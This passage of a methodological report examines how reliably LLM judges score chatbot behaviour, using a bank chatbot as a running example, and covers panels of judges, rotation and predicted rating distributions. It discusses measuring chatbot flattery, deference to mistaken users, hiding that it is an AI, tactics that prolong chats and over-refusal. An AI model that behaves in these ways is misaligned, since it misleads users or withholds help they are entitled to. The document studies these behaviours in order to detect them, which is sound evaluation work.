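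The bank's definition of helpfulness is narrower than any of these traits. A judge could probably apply the definition's three parts more consistently than the single question "Is it helpful?", but the bank would have to check this with its advisers.

### Sycophancy and written codes

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, measured all three kinds of agreement for one written code on how chatbots should behave towards users. For example, chatbots should not flatter users or claim to have a body. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether answers violated a given requirement. In a check on 90 answers, kappa was 0.71 between its labels and those of human annotators, and 0.76 among the annotators.

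That check pooled all the requirements. Huang and colleagues later collected human labels on 20 answers for each of the nine requirements and compared them with the labels from three judges. The table shows Cohen's kappa for six of the nine. The last column gives the range of kappa between pairs of judges, measured on a much larger set of answers.

| What the code forbids | People with people | Opus 4.6 with people | GPT-5.4 with people | Gemini 3.1 Pro with people | Judges with judges |
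|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented personal details | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 to 0.78 |
| Expressing emotions | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.69 to 0.77 |
| Tactics that prolong the chat | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.38 to 0.66 |
| Hiding that it is an AI | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.36 to 0.77 |
| Deferring to mistaken users | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Flattery | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.68 to 0.82 |

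With 20 answers per requirement, the figures for people could easily be off by 0.2. Even so, there were plainly large differences that the pooled kappa of 0.71 did not show. Any of the three judges could probably detect invented personal details, such as a chatbot's claim to have a sister.

Flattery is one half of what people usually mean by sycophancy, and the judges did badly at scoring it. People agreed with one another fairly well, and so did the judges, but the judges did not agree with the people. A bank that checked its judge only against other judges would see a kappa of about 0.7 or 0.8 and conclude that the judge scored flattery well. The judges seem to apply a different standard for how much praise an answer warrants.

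People agreed less on deference, the other half of sycophancy. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when a user disagrees with them, found a similar pattern. Two judges, a Llama model and GPT-5.4-mini, each had an overall kappa of 0.67 with human labels. Both did worst on what happened to the disputed claim, at 0.52 and 0.40 respectively, and the human annotators also agreed least there. GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.77 on the model's social strategy. Judges may therefore be better at recognising how a model handles a disagreement socially than at deciding whether it gave in. The rubric has to specify whether conceding part of a point counts as caving or as a fair correction.

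Judges applying the same written code can report different violation rates. GPT-5.4 found more violations than Opus 4.6 for all 26 systems tested. Huang and colleagues had revised their instructions until Opus's verdicts matched their own reading of the code, and other judges may apply the same instructions differently. Still, the three judges ranked the systems in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.96. One judge is therefore enough to compare systems under such a code, but a violation rate should always be reported with the judge's name. The same caution should apply to a developer's specification of its model's behavior, which is also a written code with some requirements that are much easier to observe than others.

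### Plain harms and medical answers

Judges do better where the harm is obvious or where they can check a claim against a source. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored 80 outputs from 1 to 5 on each of 20 safety principles, including physical harm, fraud and child safety, and counted scores of 4 and 5 as unsafe. The outputs were models' final answers to harmful requests and the reasoning that came before those answers. On final answers, two judges agreed with three human annotators at an average kappa of 0.74, and the annotators agreed with one another at 0.68. On the reasoning, the figures were 0.71 and 0.62.

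These results cover all 20 principles together, so they don't show how well judges score any one of them. Pooling the principles probably also raises the figures, because most principles don't apply to a given answer and a judge gets credit for recognizing this, for example that instructions for a weapon involve physical harm and not copyright. The results support using a judge to screen for flagrant harm, but not to score "misinformation" or "cultural respect" separately.

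The median correlation of 0.69 in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* likewise covers very different tasks. Raw agreement between judges and experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 in the 13 studies that reported it, with a median of 0.83. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in the ten that reported it. Agreement was 0.89 when judges checked whether 13,290 statements in hospital summaries were in the patient's record, compared with 0.73 when they rated mental health counselling, where quality is partly a matter of opinion. The studies used different judges and scales, so the gap is only suggestive, but it fits the other evidence.

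Two cases in the review show that a judge's high agreement with people can drop when the measure or the material changes. One judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching at least one expert is easy when the experts disagree. In another study, Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, and its agreement with people fell from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. A bank that validates its judge only on ordinary answers could miss this kind of failure, which is another reason to use paired edits.

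### The merit of research proposals

Some evaluations ask for an expert's overall opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only labels for which the researchers reported strong confidence. On these 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

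A judge that guessed on all 92 pairs would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and trying several models makes it more likely that one of them scores well by luck. Fable 5 may therefore have had little or no ability to tell the proposals apart.

The 77% is high partly because it covers only the pairs on which researchers felt sure after talking to one another. They would probably agree less on an ordinary pair of proposals. A reader of the *TASTE* forum post also objected that the evaluation gave too few resources for a considered opinion. More resources might help the models, but for now a laboratory that used a model to choose between proposals would do little better than chance.

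### Whether better rubrics or judges would help

An optimist could accept all these figures and still think a single judge could eventually score every property. On this view, agreement is low because rubrics are vague and models are weak, and both will improve.

Vague rubrics explain some of the disagreement between reviewers. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, two reviewers checked 200 of the agents' actions. Their kappa was 0.79 on whether an action was safe but only 0.17 on whether it was correct, even though they gave the same correctness label to 95.5% of the actions. One reviewer marked 197 actions correct and three uncertain, and the other marked 192 correct and eight incorrect, so they agreed only on actions they both marked correct. They had read the definition of "correct" differently. For example, reviewers might disagree about whether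 an agent acted correctly when it did something safer than what it was told to do. A sentence in the rubric saying how to score such actions would resolve this.

Weak judges also explain some of the disagreement, most obviously where three open models could not agree on what counted as a refusal. But general weakness can't explain why the same six judges had an alpha of 0.90 on one criterion and 0.03 on another.

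Human agreement under the same rubric helps to separate the explanations.

| People with one another | Judges with people | Example | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | Invented personal details | No problem to explain |
| Agree | Disagree | Flattery | The judge, or instructions that only people understand as intended |
| Disagree | Disagree | Whether a model gave in to a user | A vague rubric or a contested property |
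| Not measured | Not measured | Safety of advice, cultural sensitivity | Unknown |

A better judge can probably learn to score flattery, since people manage to apply the rubric. Where people disagree about how to score a property, a stronger judge has no agreed standard to match, so the bank has to find out whether they disagree. A better rubric may not be enough to resolve the disagreement, since the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study still disagreed when using a detailed one.

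The missing evidence on the safety of advice is easy to collect. The bank can add its policy to the rubric, for instance that the chatbot may recommend investments if it names the possible loss, and have its advisers and several judges score with the new rubric. If the judges agree with one another and with the advisers, the earlier disagreement came from the missing policy. The score would then measure compliance with that policy, whether or not the advisers think the policy is right.

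### Sorting the properties

The table sorts the properties into three groups. For the first, one judge is enough once it has passed a check against human labels on the kind of answers being evaluated. Properties in the second group need a written policy before they are scored, and the policy should be named alongside the score. For the third, a single score would hide a disagreement or imply an ability that judges have not shown. "Weak" marks a placement that new evidence could easily change.

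| Property | Placement | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements checked against a source | One validated judge | Agreement of 0.89 on hospital summaries | Good |
| Invented personal details | One validated judge | Kappa with people of 0.75 to 0.95 for three judges | Fair; only 20 answers |
| Flagrant harm | One validated judge | Kappa of 0.74, against 0.68 among people | Fair; 20 principles pooled |
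| Refusal of violent requests | One validated judge | Alpha of 0.90 among judges | Fair; no human labels, and three open judges did badly elsewhere |
| Flattery | One validated judge, but none of the three tested would pass | Kappa of 0.76 among people, 0.33 to 0.44 with judges | Weak |
| Compliance with a written code | One judge under a declared policy | Kappa of 0.71, against 0.76 among people | Fair; varies by requirement and judge |
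| Warnings in advice | One judge under a declared policy | Judges consistent with themselves but not with one another | Weak; no human labels |
| Over-refusal | One judge under a declared policy | Judges called 13% to 81% of the same requests safe | Weak; inferred from its parts |
| Giving in to a user | One judge under a declared policy | Kappa of 0.40 to 0.52 with people | Weak |
| Helpfulness of advice | One judge under a declared policy | Alpha of 0.19 among judges; correlation of 0.59 with people on a related trait | Weak |
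| Safety of advice, with no policy stated | No single score | Alpha of −0.04 among judges, and advisers who differ on principle | Fair; no human labels in the study of judges |
| Cultural sensitivity | No single score | Alpha of 0.03 to 0.19 among judges | Weak; the criterion may just be vague |
| Political even-handedness | No single score | Argument only | Weak |
| Merit of research proposals | No single score from a model | Best model 60%, people 77% | Fair; 92 pairs |

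Political even-handedness is on the list because two people can agree that an answer leans slightly left and still disagree about whether it is even-handed, if one wants equal space for both sides and the other wants space in proportion to the evidence. In Messing's study, judges were fairly consistent when they rated how conservative answers were on a scale, but agreement about slant doesn't settle whether an answer is fair. An evaluator could choose and declare one of those standards, which would move the property into the middle group, but readers who hold the other standard would have good reason to reject the score.

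The bank's "safe" label covers two questions. The first is whether an answer follows the bank's declared policy on loss warnings. One judge can score this if the advisers' labels confirm that it applies the policy correctly. The second is whether the index-fund answer suited a customer whose debts the chatbot never asked about. A judge can't settle this with a single label when advisers disagree on principle.

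## Scoring contested properties with several judges or a distribution

When advisers disagree on principle about the index-fund answer, a label of "safe" or "unsafe" hides what one side thinks. The bank could ask several judges, have judges take turns, predict how people would split, or report several scores. These methods address different errors, and some do nothing about disagreement among people.

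### How many judges a panel is worth

A panel combines several judges' scores, usually by averaging them or taking a majority vote. Three judges would give three times as much information as one if they made their errors independently. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of γ. The average of N judges then has an error variance of

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)γσ²] / N² = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)γ) / N

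Independent judges would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of independent judges:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)γ)

As N grows, this approaches 1/γ, which no panel can exceed.

| Correlation of errors | 3 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | No limit |
| 0.21 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.49 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
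| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.71 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) compared 13 judges with downloadable weights. The average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.49 on two sets of rated answers, HelpSteer 2 and HelpSteer 3, and 0.71 on a third, UltraFeedback. At a correlation of 0.49, three judges count as about 1.5 independent judges, and a panel of any size counts as at most about 2. At 0.71, the limit is about 1.4.

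But these are correlations between scores, and the formula needs correlations between errors. Judges' scores correlate partly because some answers really are better. If true quality varied as much as each judge's error, the scores of two judges with independent errors would still correlate at 0.5. Acharya and colleagues also measured whether judges came close to the reference rating on the same answers, and found a correlation between 0.45 and 0.53 on both HelpSteer 2 and UltraFeedback. The figure of 1.5 for three judges therefore still holds, but the limit of 1.4 for UltraFeedback is probably too low.

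*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how strongly judges' errors correlate. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different providers, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 RewardBench pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges made from five small open models, each with two prompts, had an error correlation of 0.21 on a larger set of pairs and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

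A panel with a high effective number can still be inaccurate, because the number measures how much the panel gains over its typical member, not how good that member is. On the same 400 pairs, the majority vote of the ten small judges was right 60% of the time, with ties counted as wrong, while that of the three strong judges was right 93% of the time. Adding five small judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the best three judges alone.

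Correlated errors also affect significance tests. Ten judges who compare two systems on 100 questions cast 1,000 votes, but votes on the same question are not independent. In one set of comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found a significant winner 79% of the time when their test counted every vote separately, and 52% of the time when it counted each question once. The bank should treat its number of questions as the sample size, however many judges it uses.

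### When a panel beats its best judge

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label whether one sentence follows from another, using items from MNLI and similar datasets. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The panel of models was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. On one dataset, its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On another, the majority vote was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the best single judge.

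The panel did better in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but the panel outperformed each combination. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller gap between same-family and cross-family correlations, and each of his three most strongly correlated pairs consisted of judges from different providers.

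Without human labels, the bank can't know which judge is best, so a panel protects it from relying on the worst one alone. If it has enough labels to compare judges, it may do as well with only the best one and can spend the rest of the budget on more questions.

### What averaging leaves in place

With several judges, the equation for a judge's rating needs a separate term for each judge's own bias:

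x_j = t + b + c_j + e_j

As before, t is the true level and e_j is random error. Now b is the bias that all the judges share, and c_j is judge j's own bias. If the judges' own biases are independent and average zero, averaging over more judges shrinks the c and e terms but not b. The effective number of judges may not reveal b either, because a constant bias doesn't affect a correlation.

Averaging also works badly when a judge fails completely. Acharya and colleagues' program recorded a score of zero whenever it couldn't read a judge's output, which happened with the smallest judge on 33% of one multilingual set. If two judges score an answer 8 and the third fails and gets a zero, the average is 5.3, but the median is still 8. For answers scored on several criteria, Acharya and colleagues recommend the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' sets of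 scores. When they replaced 30% of the scores with random extremes, the geometric median reduced the error of one three-judge panel by about 19% compared with averaging. With no scores replaced, it increased the error by at most 6.4%.

They also report cases where averaging was hundreds of times worse, but those involved scores far outside the rating scale, which a simple range check would catch. A median has a further drawback on a contested property, because if two judges apply a lenient policy and the third a strict one, the median discounts the strict judge's score as if that judge were broken.

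A panel of models also does not represent a population of people. The bank picks judges because they are available and affordable, not because they hold customers' views in the right proportions. If one of three judges calls an answer unsafe, that is not evidence that a third of customers would. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among raters, concludes that models' judgments show less disagreement than people's. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* reports that any two model annotators gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the items in one safety dataset, and it cites earlier work that found people disagree more than models do.

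### Taking turns

If the bank only needs a chatbot's average score, it can use several judges for the price of one. *CyclicJudge*, the method of Zhu and colleagues, assigns judges to answers in rotation. For one chatbot, they model the score that judge l gives to the jth answer to question i as

X_ijl = μ + α_i + β_ij + γ_l + ε_ijl

Here μ is the average score that the whole panel would give, α_i is how easy the question is, β_ij is variation between the chatbot's answers to that question, γ_l (unrelated to the correlation γ above) is how far the judge's average differs from the panel's, and ε_ijl is everything else. Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both the judges and the systems being ranked. The table gives the range of each variance across the systems on MT-Bench and MindEval, a benchmark of mental health support.

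| Source of variance | MT-Bench, scale of 1 to 10 | MindEval, scale of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.39 to 1.53 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Answer to the same question | 0 to 0.27 | 0.002 to 0.10 |
| Judge | 0.34 to 0.95 | 0.13 to 0.52 |
| Everything else | 0.56 to 1.49 | 0.06 to 0.21 |

With one judge and one answer per question, more than 94% of the variance in a system's average score on MT-Bench came from the choice of judge, because averaging over the 80 questions reduces the other sources of variance but not this one.

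Suppose the evaluator has K judges available and can collect B judgments for each of n questions. The next table compares four ways to use those judgments. It leaves out the variance between questions, which is the same for all four. The numbers come from evaluating Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench, with five judges and five judgments per question. The last column covers all five systems and shows how often the top-ranked system differed from the full panel's choice.

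| Plan | Variance of the average | For Llama | Different winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge throughout | σ²_γ + (σ²_β + σ²_ε)/(nB) | 0.506 | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | (σ²_β + σ²_γ + σ²_ε)/(nB) | 0.0047 | 33% |
| Every judge on each answer | (Kσ²_β + σ²_ε)/(nB) | 0.0058 | 27% |
| Judges in turn | (σ²_β + σ²_ε)/(nB) | 0.0034 | 20% |

Rotation beats random assignment because every judge appears equally often, so their offsets cancel exactly instead of only on average. It beats using every judge on each answer because each judgment goes to a new answer, which averages out more of the chatbot's variation. This advantage over using every judge disappears if the chatbot writes nearly the same answer each time. With 50 judgments per question, rotation disagreed with the panel about the winner 0.2% of the time, while a single judge still did so about half the time. On MindEval,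 the three plans with several judges did equally well, and a single judge disagreed with the panel about the winner 20% of the time.

The bank could give each of five judges 20 of its 100 recorded answers. It should shuffle the answers first, because otherwise one judge might get all the answers about pensions.

Rotation removes individual judges' differences from the panel's average, but not the panel's shared bias, which is part of μ. The "different winner" column therefore measures distance from the panel's opinion rather than from the truth. That opinion includes some favouritism, since Qwen's own scores tied it for first place on MT-Bench while the panel ranked it last. Rotation also can't help with a single answer, which still gets only one judge's score. If the judges apply different policies on investment advice, their average reflects a mixture of policies that nobody chose.

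### Predicting how people would split

Instead of a label, a judge can predict what share of people would give each rating. To test this, an evaluator collects several human ratings per answer and compares the two distributions. A common measure is the *Jensen–Shannon distance*. If p_k is the predicted share of people who give rating k, q_k the actual share and m_k the average of the two, the distance is

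D = √(½ Σ p_k ln(p_k/m_k) + ½ Σ q_k ln(q_k/m_k))

The Jensen-Shannon distance D, computed with natural logarithms, measures how far the judge's predicted distribution of labels is from the distribution of people's labels. D is 0 when the two distributions are the same and about 0.83 when they do not overlap. If 55% of people call an answer unsafe and the judge predicts 95%, D is about 0.34.

*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) tested how well a model judge predicts the distribution of human ratings, using 14 sets of ratings. For the unmodified judge, Qwen2.5 7B, the average distance between the predicted and human distributions was 0.565. Adjusting its output probabilities to fit human ratings reduced this to 0.377, and adjusting its internal activations reduced it to 0.352. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how people's ratings usually spread, which requires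 a training set with several ratings per answer.

An average of 0.352 is still a large error, although noise in the human ratings explains part of it. If people are evenly split and only three rate each answer, even a perfect prediction will be about 0.21 away from the observed ratings on average. On a dataset with 100 ratings per item, which has much less of this noise, the best method's distance was 0.198. The judges were small models, and none of the 14 sets measured safety, so a bank that wants to predict safety ratings would have to run its own test.

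The choice of measure also matters, because a judge can identify which items divide people and still predict the wrong shares. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses one measure for identifying those items and another for the gap between the predicted and actual shares. A judge that predicts 30% will object when 70% do has the amount of disagreement exactly right but the majority wrong. The bank should also report results separately for answers on which people agree and answers on which they split, as *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) does for emotion labels, because good predictions on the first group can hide bad ones on the second.

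### An average that describes nobody

Suppose 80% of first-time savers call the index-fund answer unsafe, but only 30% of experienced investors do. If the two groups are weighted equally, the average is 55%, which is 25 points away from both. An answer that 55% of each group called unsafe would have the same average. A judge that predicted 55% would therefore have a distance of zero from the combined ratings but miss the main fact about the answer, which is that the two groups disagree.

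Whether a majority calls the answer unsafe depends on the weights. If w is the weight of the first-time savers, the combined share is

0.80w + 0.30(1 − w) = 0.30 + 0.50w

which is above one half when w is above 0.4. A bank whose raters are mostly experienced investors would label the answer safe, and its customers might be mostly first-time savers. Reporting 80% and 30% side by side avoids hiding this choice.

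The evaluator also has to validate the judge for each group. Omar and colleagues simulated a pool of raters with a larger and a smaller group. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed their test for replacing a rater, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did. The difference can be even sharper with real raters. Narayanan found that one judge's scores followed experts' ratings but had almost no relation to crowdworkers'.

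Human scores for each group are expensive. With ten raters per group, the 80% and 30% have standard errors of about 13 and 14 points. Reducing these to about 6 takes 50 raters per group, or 10,000 ratings for 100 answers and two groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) combines model labels with human ones and collects more human labels from groups where the model makes more errors. In simulations, this gave more precise estimates for a minority group than spreading the labels evenly, especially when the group was small, but slightly worse estimates for the majority group.

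A model can also estimate a group's opinion directly. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. For women, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. This is useful when only a few raters are available, but so few raters give an imprecise estimate. If a group is evenly split on whether a comment is toxic, the share of five randomly chosen members who find it toxic has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Amin and colleagues expect models to do worse on small or very specific groups, and they consider people indispensable when a decision's legitimacy depends on their participation.

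Giving a model some of a person's ratings also helps it predict that person's other ratings. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100. GPT-5's predictions of a person's other ratings were off by about 20 points on average when it was given 100 of that person's own ratings, and by about 26 when it was given the average ratings for the same requests instead.

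### One score for each policy

The bank can also write down each side's standard and have the judge apply them separately. One standard might require an answer to name the possible loss. A stricter one might also require the chatbot to ask about debts before recommending an investment. The judge then answers two questions that people can check, and the bank reports how many answers meet each standard. Each standard needs its own set of judgments and a set of human labels to validate them.

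Scores for separate criteria work the same way. An answer can name the loss clearly but ignore the customer's circumstances, and scoring the two separately shows which part needs work. Scores by policy don't show how many people support each policy. Measuring that requires a survey or ratings by group.

### Sending split answers to people

Disagreement between judges can help to find contested answers. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed much more on texts that also divided people. The bank could therefore have three judges score each answer and send its advisers every answer the judges disagree on.

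Kohli's results show how much human review this plan requires and which errors it misses. His nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and disagreed on 681. Measured against the human majority, the judges were wrong on about 29 of the unanimous items, and their majority vote was wrong on about 251 of the others. Sending every disputed item to people would have exposed about 90% of the errors but required them to read 68% of the items. It would have missed the remaining errors because all the judges made them together. The bank should therefore have its advisers also check a random sample of the unanimous answers.

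Three judges would disagree less often than nine, so the advisers would have fewer items to read but would miss more errors. *Trust or Escalate*, a method that Kohli cites, uses a single model's confidence to choose which items people review. With either method, the advisers' review can correct the judges' mistakes and record both sides' reasons, but it can't settle a disagreement over principle.

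### Making a release decision

The table gives the cost of each option for the bank's 100 answers.

| Option | Cost | Error it addresses | What it leaves | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 300 judgments | Errors peculiar to one judge | Shared errors; disagreement among people | "These judges, taken together, rate this answer safe." |
| Judges in turn | 100 judgments | Differences in the judges' average severity | The panel's own bias; scores for single answers | "The panel would give this chatbot about this average." |
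| Predicted distribution | 100 judgments, plus several human ratings per answer for training and testing | Treating a split as agreement | Differences between groups | "About 55% of people like our raters would object." |
| Scores by group | Up to 10,000 human ratings, or model estimates checked against fewer | An average that describes neither group | Which group should count for more | "80% of first-time savers and 30% of experienced investors object." |
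| Scores by policy or criterion | 100 judgments for each, plus labels to validate it | Mixing different standards in one score | Which policy is right | "93 answers name the loss, and 85 also meet the debt rule." |
| Split answers to people | 300 judgments, plus the advisers' time | Mistakes on which judges disagree | Mistakes the judges share; disagreement on principle | "Advisers reviewed every answer on which the judges split." |

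Several scores can still lead to one decision. Suppose the bank will release the chatbot only if at most 7% of its answers break the rules. If the chatbot meets that limit under both policies, the bank can release it without settling the disagreement, and if it exceeds the limit under both, the bank should hold it back. The disagreement matters only when the chatbot meets the limit under one policy but not the other, for example if 4% of its answers break the loss policy and 12% break the stricter one.

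Weighting the two policies equally would then produce an average of 8% and block the release, while giving the loss policy three quarters of the weight would produce 6% and allow it. An evaluator who averages the two scores has therefore decided whether the release goes ahead, perhaps without noticing. That decision belongs to whoever answers for customers' losses, such as the bank's risk committee, after hearing from customers and within the regulator's requirements. The committee should fix the weights, or choose one policy, before it sees the results, and publish its reasons with the separate scores.

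Giving each group a veto would also avoid weights. The chatbot could then not give an answer that most members of any group call unsafe. This protects small groups, but it needs enough raters from each one. If 40% of a group would call an answer unsafe, six or more of ten randomly chosen members will call it unsafe about 17% of the time. With six such groups, at least one would veto the answer by chance about two times in three.

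Sometimes the bank can change the chatbot instead. If the chatbot asks about debts before it recommends a fund, its answers may satisfy both policies, but customers who wanted a quick reply will have to answer an extra question.
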